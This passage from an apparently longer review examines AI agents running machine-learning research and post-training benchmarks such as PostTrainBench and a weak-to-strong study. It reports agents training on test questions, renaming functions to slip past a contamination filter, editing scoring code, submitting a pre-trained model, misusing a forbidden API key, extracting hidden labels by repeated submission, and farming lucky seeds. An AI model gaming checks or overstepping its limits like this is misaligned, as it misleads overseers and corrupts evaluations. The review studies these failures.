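| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
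| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Nearly all of the difference between Codex's average gap (0.231) and Claude's (0.052) comes from one recording, though Askarbekuly and colleagues count the first hypothesis as confirmed because of that difference. The held-out set contained only two recordings that were not recitations, so missing one adds 0.5 to the score, and the second Codex program missed one. Without that mistake, Codex's average gap would be 0.065, only slightly larger than Claude's.

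The second hypothesis was partly right. The large difference seen in the first study disappeared, and Codex did better than Claude at detecting and dividing verses, with more consistent results and an average held-out error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. The researchers had expected Codex's work not to transfer, and say the result reversed their view. The third hypothesis was right for every run.

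None of the Codex programs in the second study contained memorised verse numbers. Because the four changes were made at the same time, we can't tell how much each one contributed. The held-out set and the hiding of correct answers probably mattered more than telling the agents, because memorised answers don't improve the final result on a held-out set, and hidden answers are harder to collect.

Codex's held-out error in its first and third runs was about ten times its score during the search, yet those runs produced two of the three best programs on held-out data. As in conventional sweeps, a big gap doesn't show that the selection was poor. Results from two further tools, which a collaborator tested less formally, suggest the same. Cursor, which stopped after five to nine experiments, was the only tool to score better on held-out recordings than during the search, and it had the worst held-out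 results.

The best program now runs in the app. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings (lower is better), compared with 0.760 for the program the developers had built by hand over several months. One missed rejection accounts for 0.5 of the older program's score, so the improvement on verses is closer to threefold than tenfold. The developers also chose the winner by its held-out score, so that score slightly overstates how well the program would do on new recordings.

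Before the researchers isolated the runs properly, agents could pass information from one run to another. One Codex run read the unfinished work of a Claude run through a shared version-control database. Claude twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, though no later run picked them up. The researchers discarded the second study's contaminated runs and restarted each one with a fresh copy of the files. Leaks like these would also invalidate a guarantee based on short messages, because it accounts only for information sent through the intended channel.

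### Validation gaps under six search methods

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search methods on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as protecting a model against poisoned data or training it with very few labels. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so they differed only in how they searched. Each method was allowed 100 steps per task and received only validation scores. The program with the best validation score was then scored on a hidden test set. Each method ran three times on each task, for 324 runs in total.

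Improvement is the gain over the starting program's score, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. For a few tasks with no worst possible score, the starting score is used instead. The validation gap is the absolute difference between improvement on the validation set and improvement on the test set.

| Agent | Search method | Average validation gap | Average test improvement |
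|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.025 | 0.193 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 0.027 | 0.178 |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy's keep-or-discard loop | 0.033 | 0.192 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Independent ideas, tested in turn | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.045 | 0.151 |

The gaps are between 13% and 30% of the improvement on the test set, so much of the validation gains carried over on average. The three agents that improved most also had the smallest gaps. Across individual runs, however, the size of the gap was only weakly correlated with the test result (rank correlation 0.10, not statistically significant).

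These gaps measure overfitting imperfectly. They are absolute differences, so they do not distinguish a test result that is worse than the validation result from one that is better. Zou and colleagues also count any result below the starting program as zero improvement, which hides how much harm a bad choice did. Still, a simple loop that keeps every apparent improvement did not produce unusually large gaps in 100 steps, and more elaborate searches did not reliably reduce them.

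### Why the results differ

| Search | Validation data | What the agent could see | Candidates | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, main runs | 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens of text | Scores only | Up to several hundred | Close to the validation scores |
| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | 200 to 5,000 examples, or 5 million tokens of text | Examples and labels | Not stated | Large gaps at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
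| Zou and colleagues | Varies by task | Scores only | 100 | Moderate gaps |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Six models | Results of all six | 34 | No improvement |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | 258 recordings | Recordings, and correct answers after mistakes | 12 to 30 | Not measured, but Codex memorised answers |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, second study | 151 recordings | Recordings, but no answers after mistakes | 7 to 22 | Large gaps, but good programs |

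The number of candidates does not distinguish the searches whose validation gains carried over to new data from those whose gains did not. The gains from the search with the most candidates carried over well, while a search with 34 candidates showed no gain on new data.

Access to the validation examples matters much more. An agent that can open the validation file can train on the examples or copy the answers into its code in a single edit, whereas an agent that sees only scores learns a little about the examples from each submission. AIRA2's results fit this pattern, since its agents did not overfit a search set whose labels were hidden. In the recitation study, the agents developed their programs on the same recordings used to score those programs, so the scores were closer to training scores than to validation scores. The held-out recordings provided the first independent check.

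Whether validation gains carry over also depends on the number of independent cases of whatever has to generalise, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in a file. Aggarwal and colleagues had 107 tasks, but they wanted predictions for new models and had only six models. The Kaggle brain-decoding competition had 1,745 public test recordings from a handful of people. The recitation app needs to reject recordings that aren't recitations, and its held-out set contained two such recordings. For n = 6, the theorem allows an error of 55 percentage points even for a single method chosen before any search.

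New data can also differ in kind from the validation data, as the harder images in Recht and colleagues' study did. Limiting the search cannot prevent the resulting drop in performance, though in that study the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

Agents could soon run searches far larger than any of these. With one-bit feedback, a search with 10,000 trials and 100 improvements would need about 127,000 validation examples to keep the 4.7-point guarantee that Bertran and colleagues had with 5,000. That many examples are easy to get for next-word prediction, but much harder to get for long tasks that an agent needs hours to attempt and a person has to mark.

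## PostTrainBench and agents that post-train language models

Validation examples are hard to keep away from an agent that works on language models, because anyone can download most well-known benchmarks with their answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions on post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with another question. Developers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often with reinforcement learning.

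Each agent gets one base model, one benchmark, an H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The four base models are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. There are seven benchmarks:

- AIME 2025 (competition maths) and GSM8K (school maths)
- GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at graduate level)
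- HumanEval (short Python functions)
- BFCL (function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly written call to a program)
- ArenaHard (creative writing) and HealthBench (medical conversations), both marked by another language model

PostTrainBench has 28 tasks. The agent may not train on questions or answers from the benchmark used to score it, change the scoring script, or start from any model except the assigned one. After the run, another language-model agent judges whether the code follows these rules. If it flags the run, the run gets the score the base model had before the agent trained it.

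In PostTrainBench, an agent may run the scoring script on the target benchmark any number of times. Rank and colleagues call the final test set held-out, but it is held out only from training. An agent can therefore choose a checkpoint using the same questions that determine its final score, and there is no separate set of questions to check the chosen checkpoint. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

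### One run, from baseline to final checkpoint

Rank and colleagues publish a shortened log in which Claude Opus 4.5 trains Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The agent made a to-do list, checked the timer and tested the base model on 20 HumanEval problems, none of which the base model solved.

The agent then searched the web for programming exercises with solutions and wrote a training script that filtered out contaminated examples. The filter listed more than 70 function names from HumanEval and rejected any exercise that defined a function with one of those names. This was sensible, but it would miss a copied problem if the function had been renamed.

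The first training run used 203,178 examples and would have taken almost 15 hours. It timed out at 38%, after 5 hours and 43 minutes. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. The scoring script then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. The trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, and the agent submitted that model. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the model that runs the agent.

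The agent chose between only two working models, and most searches in PostTrainBench were similarly small. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script for each task, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Nearly all the versions used supervised fine-tuning and differed in their data and settings.

### What the scores measured

In March 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official assistants that the base models' own developers had trained.

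| Benchmark | Base models | Base models shown worked examples | Best agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

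Each benchmark's weight in the average is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

so closing a tenth of the gap between the base and official models counts the same on every benchmark. By this measure Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap on average, but 89% on function calling and only 9% on creative writing.

Some of the gain came from learning the answer format. Guessing on GPQA should give 25%, but the base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required form. The agent raised the score to 25.5%, which closes 61% of the gap on that benchmark but is about what guessing would achieve.

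The third column shows the base models' scores without training, when the prompt contains a few worked examples and leaves out the chat template (the fixed markup that separates a user's words from the model's). The best agent's entire lead over these untrained models comes from function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, the untrained models do slightly better.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Agents have been approaching that level. Opus 4.7 took first place on PostTrainBench's public leaderboard in April 2026, and the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. The official models still average 51.1%, though their developers typically used far more computing time.

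### Breaking the rules

In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the scoring software to raise its score, and another downloaded a finished assistant instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added the judge.

Agents still broke the rules, even though they often acknowledged them in their own notes. In a later group of agents, the audits produced 23 flags for contamination, spread over five agents:

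- Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval.
- GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag.
- Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four different benchmarks, and MiniMax M2.5 on GPQA and BFCL. Rank and colleagues do not give separate totals for these two.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some agents blatantly put benchmark questions in their training data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times and explained in a comment that this was "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and, in one case, added "_custom" to the function names, which would have got them past the filter that Opus 4.5 wrote in the example run. In another case, Opus 4.6 loaded a public programming dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, which could have been an honest mistake.

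GPT-5.1 Codex Max may also have broken the rule by mistake. The public copy of the function-calling benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. The agent often failed to detect this, and broke the rule with three of the four base models.

The same audits found one case of model substitution. After several failed attempts at training Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's own finished assistant instead and wrote in its script that it was doing so. The penalty gives an agent little reason not to try this, because a flagged run gets the base model's score, which is roughly what Kimi K2.5 would have got by submitting nothing.

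Some benchmarks need an OpenAI API key for grading, and the instructions forbid using it for anything else. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use the key to generate training data. Several training runs then produced garbled text, and around the seventh hour the agent used the key to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

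Rank and colleagues have only thin evidence for the worrying correlation they see between capability and rule-breaking. The best agent, Opus 4.6, had the most flags, but it ran every task three times. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran each task once, so Opus 4.6 had three times as many chances to be flagged. It was flagged in 14% of its runs, a rate either of the other two would match with four flags in 28 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall, also ran three times and had no flags.

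For model selection, the more important result is that an agent can find an exploit without trying many candidates if it knows where the test questions are. The earlier arithmetic for a rare exploit assumed that one candidate in 1,000 had one. If Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight scripts per task, its 12 flags amount to about one for every 20 to 55 scripts.

Evidence is mixed on whether stricter prompts reduce cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the agent could look up a user's or device's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. Judges counted 60.2% of runs as cheating when the prompt said nothing about validity, and 54.0% when it warned against such shortcuts. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the improvement. However, *Aligning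 Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary experiments that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The two papers used different tasks, and planted shortcuts are probably easier to stumble on than those in ordinary research code.

### Detecting the cases and revising the benchmark

PostTrainBench's original judge ran on GPT-5.1 Codex. It read the code from each run and gave one verdict on contamination and another on the use of disallowed models. It was instructed to report contamination if the arguments for it outweighed those against. Its instructions did not cover the rule against using outside APIs to generate training data, so a run could break that rule and still pass both checks.

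The judge's instructions also left room for disagreement about contamination. They allowed agents to look at the benchmark questions as long as the questions didn't go into the training data, yet Rank and colleagues list "evaluation guided data generation" as a form of contamination. Opus 4.6, for instance, studied which function-calling questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. This would be good preparation for a test with new questions, but here the same questions decide the final score.

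Agents also influenced the scoring in ways that fitted neither verdict. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B with the wrong chat template, then relabelled the model as a different type so the scoring script would apply a template that suited it. The agent described the trick in its final message. In March, the benchmark's maintainers repeated the affected runs of five agents that had edited the chat template.

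Li and colleagues report that the maintainers re-audited the leaderboard after agents built training data around test items, generated training data with outside models, and submitted already-trained assistants instead of the base model they were assigned.

A re-audit could easily change the ranking. In March, Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.6 points. Function calling makes up about 7.5% of the average, and each base model a quarter of that. If an agent had run each task once and the judge missed one contaminated function-calling model that scored 90%, the agent's average would rise by

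0.0746 × (90 − 1.5) / 4 ≈ 1.65 points

which is as large as the lead. Averaging over three runs, as Rank and colleagues did for the leading agents, cuts the effect to about 0.55 points and also reduces ordinary luck. Even so, the lead was only about 1.3 standard errors, so the order of the top two would have been uncertain even if the judge had missed nothing.

Audits are hard to improve because the evidence is often a line or two in a long record. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of research agents' work that contained cheating, which was natural in 41 and inserted by the researchers in 128. The typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. They asked language models to identify the offending commands and scored the models with F1, which combines the share of offending commands found with the share of accusations that were correct. The best model, Claude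 Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether an agent cheated at all, so PostTrainBench's judge may do better than this score suggests. But every record in the test contained cheating, so the test didn't measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent.

*MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, also replaces a flagged run's score with the base score before averaging three runs. Its audits distinguish data that an agent could have reached, data it opened, and data it used improperly. However, the reported audit covers only one of the three runs for each benchmark, so cheating in the other two could still raise the average.

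### A narrow model that beat Google's

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own assistant, built from the same base model, scores 67%. This is the strongest result in PostTrainBench for an agent beating human developers. The agent is thought to have done this by spending all ten hours on that one skill, which no rule forbids, whereas Google had to produce a model that could also chat, reason, write code and handle several languages.

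A difference of 22 points is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. Even if the benchmark had only 100 questions, the difference would be about four standard errors. Rank and colleagues highlight two other, smaller wins over official models. The agents' version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91% on function calling, against 84% for the official version, and their version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33% on GPQA, against 31%. With 448 questions, the two-point difference on GPQA could easily be chance. All three wins are also the best results from more than 600 runs, so they probably overstate the agents' ability somewhat.

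A better reason to be cautious about the 89% is that the agent trained on test questions for three of the four base models on this benchmark. Its average there was 30.8%, about what it would get if four of its 12 runs scored 90% and the rest got the base score. The 89% run should be one that the judge cleared, but Rank and colleagues don't say which base model the agent left uncontaminated. Testing the model on new function-calling questions would be an easy way to settle the matter.

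The results include no such test and no scores outside the target benchmark. Rank and colleagues say that ten hours of training for function calling makes a model "less general", which is very likely true, but they did not measure how much ability it lost. It could have become useless at conversation, or it could be about as good as the base model at everything else. The agent's model has therefore been compared with Google's assistant only on the benchmark the agent was training for. Whether such a specialized model counts as an edge solution depends on what its developers wanted.

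The benchmark's overall average doesn't fill this gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the average as reflecting "broad post-training competence". That fairly describes the agent, which has to handle 28 tasks, but not the models it trains. Each of the 28 models is trained for one benchmark, and nobody tests it on the other six.

The scoring scripts for all seven benchmarks already exist, so a developer could easily change the selection rule to require that an agent keep six scores above a set level while it improves the seventh. The agents would then have to find a different recipe, and the comparison with Google's assistant would be much fairer.

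### A more structured agent

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked in *AutoTrainess* whether agents would do better with some of the habits of experienced engineers. Their system gives an agent written procedures and scripts for four jobs: preparing data, training, evaluating, and keeping a log to help plan the next experiment. The agent must check how the benchmark presents its questions before it formats any data. It must also use one fixed training program and run a small trial before each large supervised run.

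| Agent | Ordinary tools | AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

Any one of these gains might be due to chance. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 in Codex averaged 20.2% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, so two runs could easily differ by three or four points. But all three comparisons favour AutoTrainess, by an average of 4.9 points, which would rarely happen by chance. Yu and colleagues used an H20 GPU instead of an H100, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

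Removing one part of the system at a time gave odder results. On Qwen3-4B, the full system scored 32.6% and ordinary tools scored 26.7%. Removing the training procedures lowered the system's score to 20.2%, and removing either the evaluation or the logging procedures lowered it to about 24%, so each partial system did worse than ordinary tools. The parts may depend on one another, or single runs may be too noisy for this kind of comparison.

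The difference in final score came from the size of the improvements, not their number. The full system trained and evaluated 111 candidates and kept seven improvements. Without the training procedures, the agent also kept seven, from 58 candidates, but its final score was more than 12 points lower.

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the gains to matching the benchmark and correcting specific weaknesses. The model improved in 8 of the 26 attempts where the agent chose data resembling the benchmark, and in 7 of the 31 where it changed the chat template. It improved in only 1 of the 35 attempts that used a more general technique, training on pairs of better and worse answers. On HealthBench, the full system used its evaluation results to write new medical examples that targeted the model's remaining weaknesses. Without the evaluation procedures, the agent mostly reused the same data with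 new seeds and settings, and made much less progress.

AutoTrainess uses test data in a way that is close to what Rank and colleagues count as contamination. After each evaluation, it requires the agent to study 15 randomly chosen test examples, including the correct answers, and use the failures to plan the next round of training. AutoTrainess also filters leaked test data out of the training set, so the agent doesn't simply copy the answers. But the benchmark still influences the choice of training data throughout the search, and it also provides the final score.

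The agents also preferred to build on their best checkpoint so far. They continued from an earlier trained model 322 times and went back to the base model 133 times, probably because continuing takes less time and they had only ten hours. Building on earlier checkpoints makes auditing harder, because the final model can keep what an early checkpoint learned from test questions even if the script for the last round of training doesn't use any.

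## Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

Each agent in PostTrainBench had to deliver one trained model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nine agents instead looked for a training method better than the ones researchers already had. A method is harder to judge than a model because it should produce good models on average, and one lucky run can make a mediocre method look excellent.

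### Learning from a weaker teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with labels from a less capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied it as a stand-in for a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. A small model learns a task from correct labels and becomes the teacher. The teacher labels new examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model (the student) trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, to show how well the student could have done. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

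PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test examples right and the ceiling, the copy trained on correct labels, gets 80%. A student that gets only 60% has learned nothing beyond its teacher and has a PGR of 0. At 64.6% its PGR is 0.23, and at 79.4% it is 0.97. Dividing by the 20-point gap also magnifies noise, so a chance one-point rise in the student's accuracy raises the PGR by 0.05.

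### How the agents searched

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. One fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so at least 400 runs would fit in 800 hours, one after another.

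The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because they could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones. But the gap is very large, and two people could not have tried nearly as many things in a week.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. During development, Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when every agent could browse a local copy of all the findings, because a keyword search returned only what an agent already knew to look for.

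Agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned the PGR. This protects the measurement much as AIRA2's orchestrator does. However, agents could submit as often as they liked, and the chat task had no additional dataset for checking the winner. The researchers acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set. Some of its examples came from different datasets than the training examples, which makes it a broader test but doesn't stop agents from adapting to it.

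### Shortcuts that nobody had predicted

The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to gaming, and none of them foresaw what the agents did.

On the maths task, the student has to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually the right one, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models, so that no single model's style would dominate. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that had written them, and found which groups contained more correct ones. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the coding solutions, then read off the results.

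The study was meant to find methods that work when nobody can test the answers directly, so running the code to check a program defeats its purpose, even though an engineer would rightly prefer that to asking a weak teacher. The PGR doesn't show whether a student learned from its teacher or got the answers another way.

A fresh test set might not have exposed these tricks. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test examples from a different source, presumably because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat preferences only, and kept maths and code for checking the results.

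Agents also extracted labels from the scoring service. An agent submits its predictions, changes its answer to one test example and submits again. If the PGR rises, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. The agents used this method to learn the labels of the five examples they were least sure about. Five labels add very little to the score on a large test set, but the method can be repeated for every example. With 2,000 examples, 2,000 further submissions would reveal every label and allow a perfect score. The one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues tested would not hide the labels either, because an agent only needs to know whether the score improved.

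Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so the 0.97 should not depend on any trick they recognised. Neither account gives the number of disqualified entries.

### Hunting for lucky seeds

In the remaining form of gaming, an agent trained models with the same method but many different seeds, submitted the results and kept the model with the highest score. In the extreme case, it used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process. This needs no flaw in the data or the scoring service.

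A model's score here has three parts: the average quality of the method, the effect of the particular seed, and luck with the test examples. Picking the best seed selects for seed effects and luck, which aren't properties of the method. It's reasonable to deploy the chosen model if it also does well on new data, but picking the best seed doesn't help someone who wants a better method, because the next user will start from a different seed.

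If the student's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 seeds is about 1.9 points above the method's average. With the 20-point gap from the example, this adds 0.09 to the PGR. The best of 400 seeds adds about 0.15. Gains of this size are enough to reorder methods near the top of a leaderboard, but far too small to raise the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97.

The loop is harder to assess because the winning model teaches the next generation. A model that is truly better makes a better teacher, but one that won because its quirks happened to suit the test examples will put those quirks into the labels it produces. Over several generations, information about the test set can get into the weights even though no agent has seen a test label.

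Changing the seed can shift a score by much more than one point. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and recipes that were all smaller than the gap between these runs. Two of the three scores are close, so the low one may reflect an occasional failure rather than evenly spread variation. If so, a search over seeds would mostly avoid such failures.

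One defence against seed-hunting is to combine several seeds within the method. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 models with different seeds and combines their predictions. If the seeds' effects are independent, this cuts the noise to about a quarter, so seed-hunting gains much less.

Agents in other experiments have used the same trick. Li and colleagues, who included a version of the weak-to-strong task in their collection of cheating records, list cherry-picked seeds among the few kinds of cheating that arose naturally in their early experiments. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, ran teams of four to six Claude agents that competed on a shared leaderboard. It calls the behaviour "lottery-farming" in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. One agent decided that the hidden metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in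 a row. In another run, where a language model graded a blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher grade. The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the researchers asked the agents to go back to doing good research, the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

Telling an agent the real goal may not help much. A commenter on Arcadia's post told Claude that the goal was to do well on a hidden test set and allowed it 20 submissions to a validation set. Claude's last 13 submissions differed only in their seeds. Arcadia says its most successful run was one where the metric reached its maximum almost immediately. Since the agents could no longer raise the score, they made up harder tests and used those to improve their methods.

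### Why a cap on submissions helped so little

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit the researchers considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score.

The winner's curse suggests why, because it grows slowly with the number of candidates. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of the luck in the winner's score, and a cap of ten still leaves almost half of it. The other tricks need even fewer attempts. Learning five labels takes about five extra submissions, and confirming that the most common answer is usually right takes only one or two.

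A small cap also makes honest research harder, because agents use their scores to learn which ideas work. Making the final choice on a separate set would have protected against lucky seeds and extracted labels while hindering research less, though it would not have protected against shortcuts in the data.

### What survived on new tasks

The researchers took two of the methods found on chat preferences and applied them to maths and code. They allowed themselves to tune settings such as the learning rate but not to add or remove components.

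| Method | Chat preferences | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Worse than before |

The score of 0.94 on maths is strong evidence that the best method really works. A lucky seed or a label extracted from the chat task would not help on maths, and most of the existing methods the researchers tuned score only around 0.2. The score of 0.47 on code is double the human baseline. Retuning the settings probably raised these scores a little, but not enough to explain the gaps.

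The researchers traced the second method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the student's own guesses before any training, which are much less accurate for code than for maths. The method's score on chat preferences was sound, but it depended on those guesses being accurate enough, as they happened to be for chat. More chat data would not have revealed this dependence.

A third test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, on data about which replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If they are right, nobody has reported trying the best method at production scale.

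That weaker method estimates how often the teacher mislabels different kinds of example, then combines these estimates with the student's own preferences to correct the labels. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they made the model choose "A" or "B" in a single token without reasoning first. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the method, but it does show that a large gain on small models can disappear when the conditions that produced it change.

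### Many agents, few ideas

In the main run, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different vague suggestion to start from, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. They also ran nine agents without these suggestions, and those agents quickly settled on a few approaches, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

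To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mixture at each point in the search:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If five work on one family and two on each of two others, it is about 1.4 bits, and if all nine work on the same one, it is zero. The entropy stayed up in the team with assigned directions and fell quickly in the team without them.

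The undirected team still reached nearly three times the human baseline, but it progressed more slowly than the directed team and finished with a lower score. Many of its candidates were variations on the same few ideas, so the number of submissions would exaggerate how widely it had searched. Chance also affects the scores of near-copies in similar ways, as it did with the ImageNet classifiers, which limits how much testing many of them can inflate the best score. But the researchers ran only one team of each kind, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, found no correlation between the diversity of ideas and performance.

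Wen and colleagues also tracked whether a longer search made the methods more complex, which could leave them suited to only one dataset. They measured complexity by the number of lines of code, the number of lines in a short summary of the method, and a rating by Claude. All three rose with the PGR at first. Later the PGR kept rising while complexity stayed almost level, partly because the agents regularly removed components to see whether they mattered.

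This eases the concern that winning methods will be unreadable, but it is less informative about overfitting. An agent can switch to a luckier seed or adjust a threshold to suit the test set without adding any code. The late gains could be real refinements, adaptation to the test set, or both, and the complexity curves look the same in each case.

### A method its developers call alien

Most of the agents' ideas struck Wen and colleagues as simple and intuitive. They call a few alien, and their example is Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It throws away half of the teacher's labels and trains the student on the rest. To decide which half to keep, it looks at how the untrained student represents each example internally, as a point in a space where similar examples lie close together. Each example then gets a score with four ingredients:

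- whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the example's position
- how many of its nearest neighbours have the same label
- how crowded its neighbourhood is
- how close the teacher's confidence is to a preferred middle level, at about 89% for one of the two answers

The method puts the four on a common scale, adds them with different weights and keeps the top half, with both answers equally represented.

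Most of this is easy to understand. If the teacher labels one example differently from all its neighbours, the label is probably a mistake. The last ingredient is stranger, because it favours labels with 89% confidence over labels with 99% confidence. According to a comment in the published outline, very confident labels may come from a shortcut. That could explain why the rule might help, but it isn't evidence that the rule did help.

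The outline alone can't show which ingredient produced the gain, or whether the weights merely suited the test set, but experiments could. There are 15 ways to use at least one of the four ingredients, so training each version with three seeds would take 45 runs, or less than 90 hours on one GPU. These tests would also show where the method fails. For instance, if the teacher makes the same mistake on a whole cluster of similar examples, neighbouring examples will have the same wrong label, and the method will probably keep it.

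A person could probably find out, at a modest cost, why Overlap Density works, but not from the score or by reading the code. Wen and colleagues say understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing those methods would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. Arcadia has already seen its agents' descriptions become unreadable during long runs, as in a late submission about "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0".

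### How an accepted cheat spreads

The nine agents could read one another's findings and reuse one another's code, so the others could have imitated a gamed result that scored high. Wen and colleagues do not report whether this happened. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested for this kind of imitation in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

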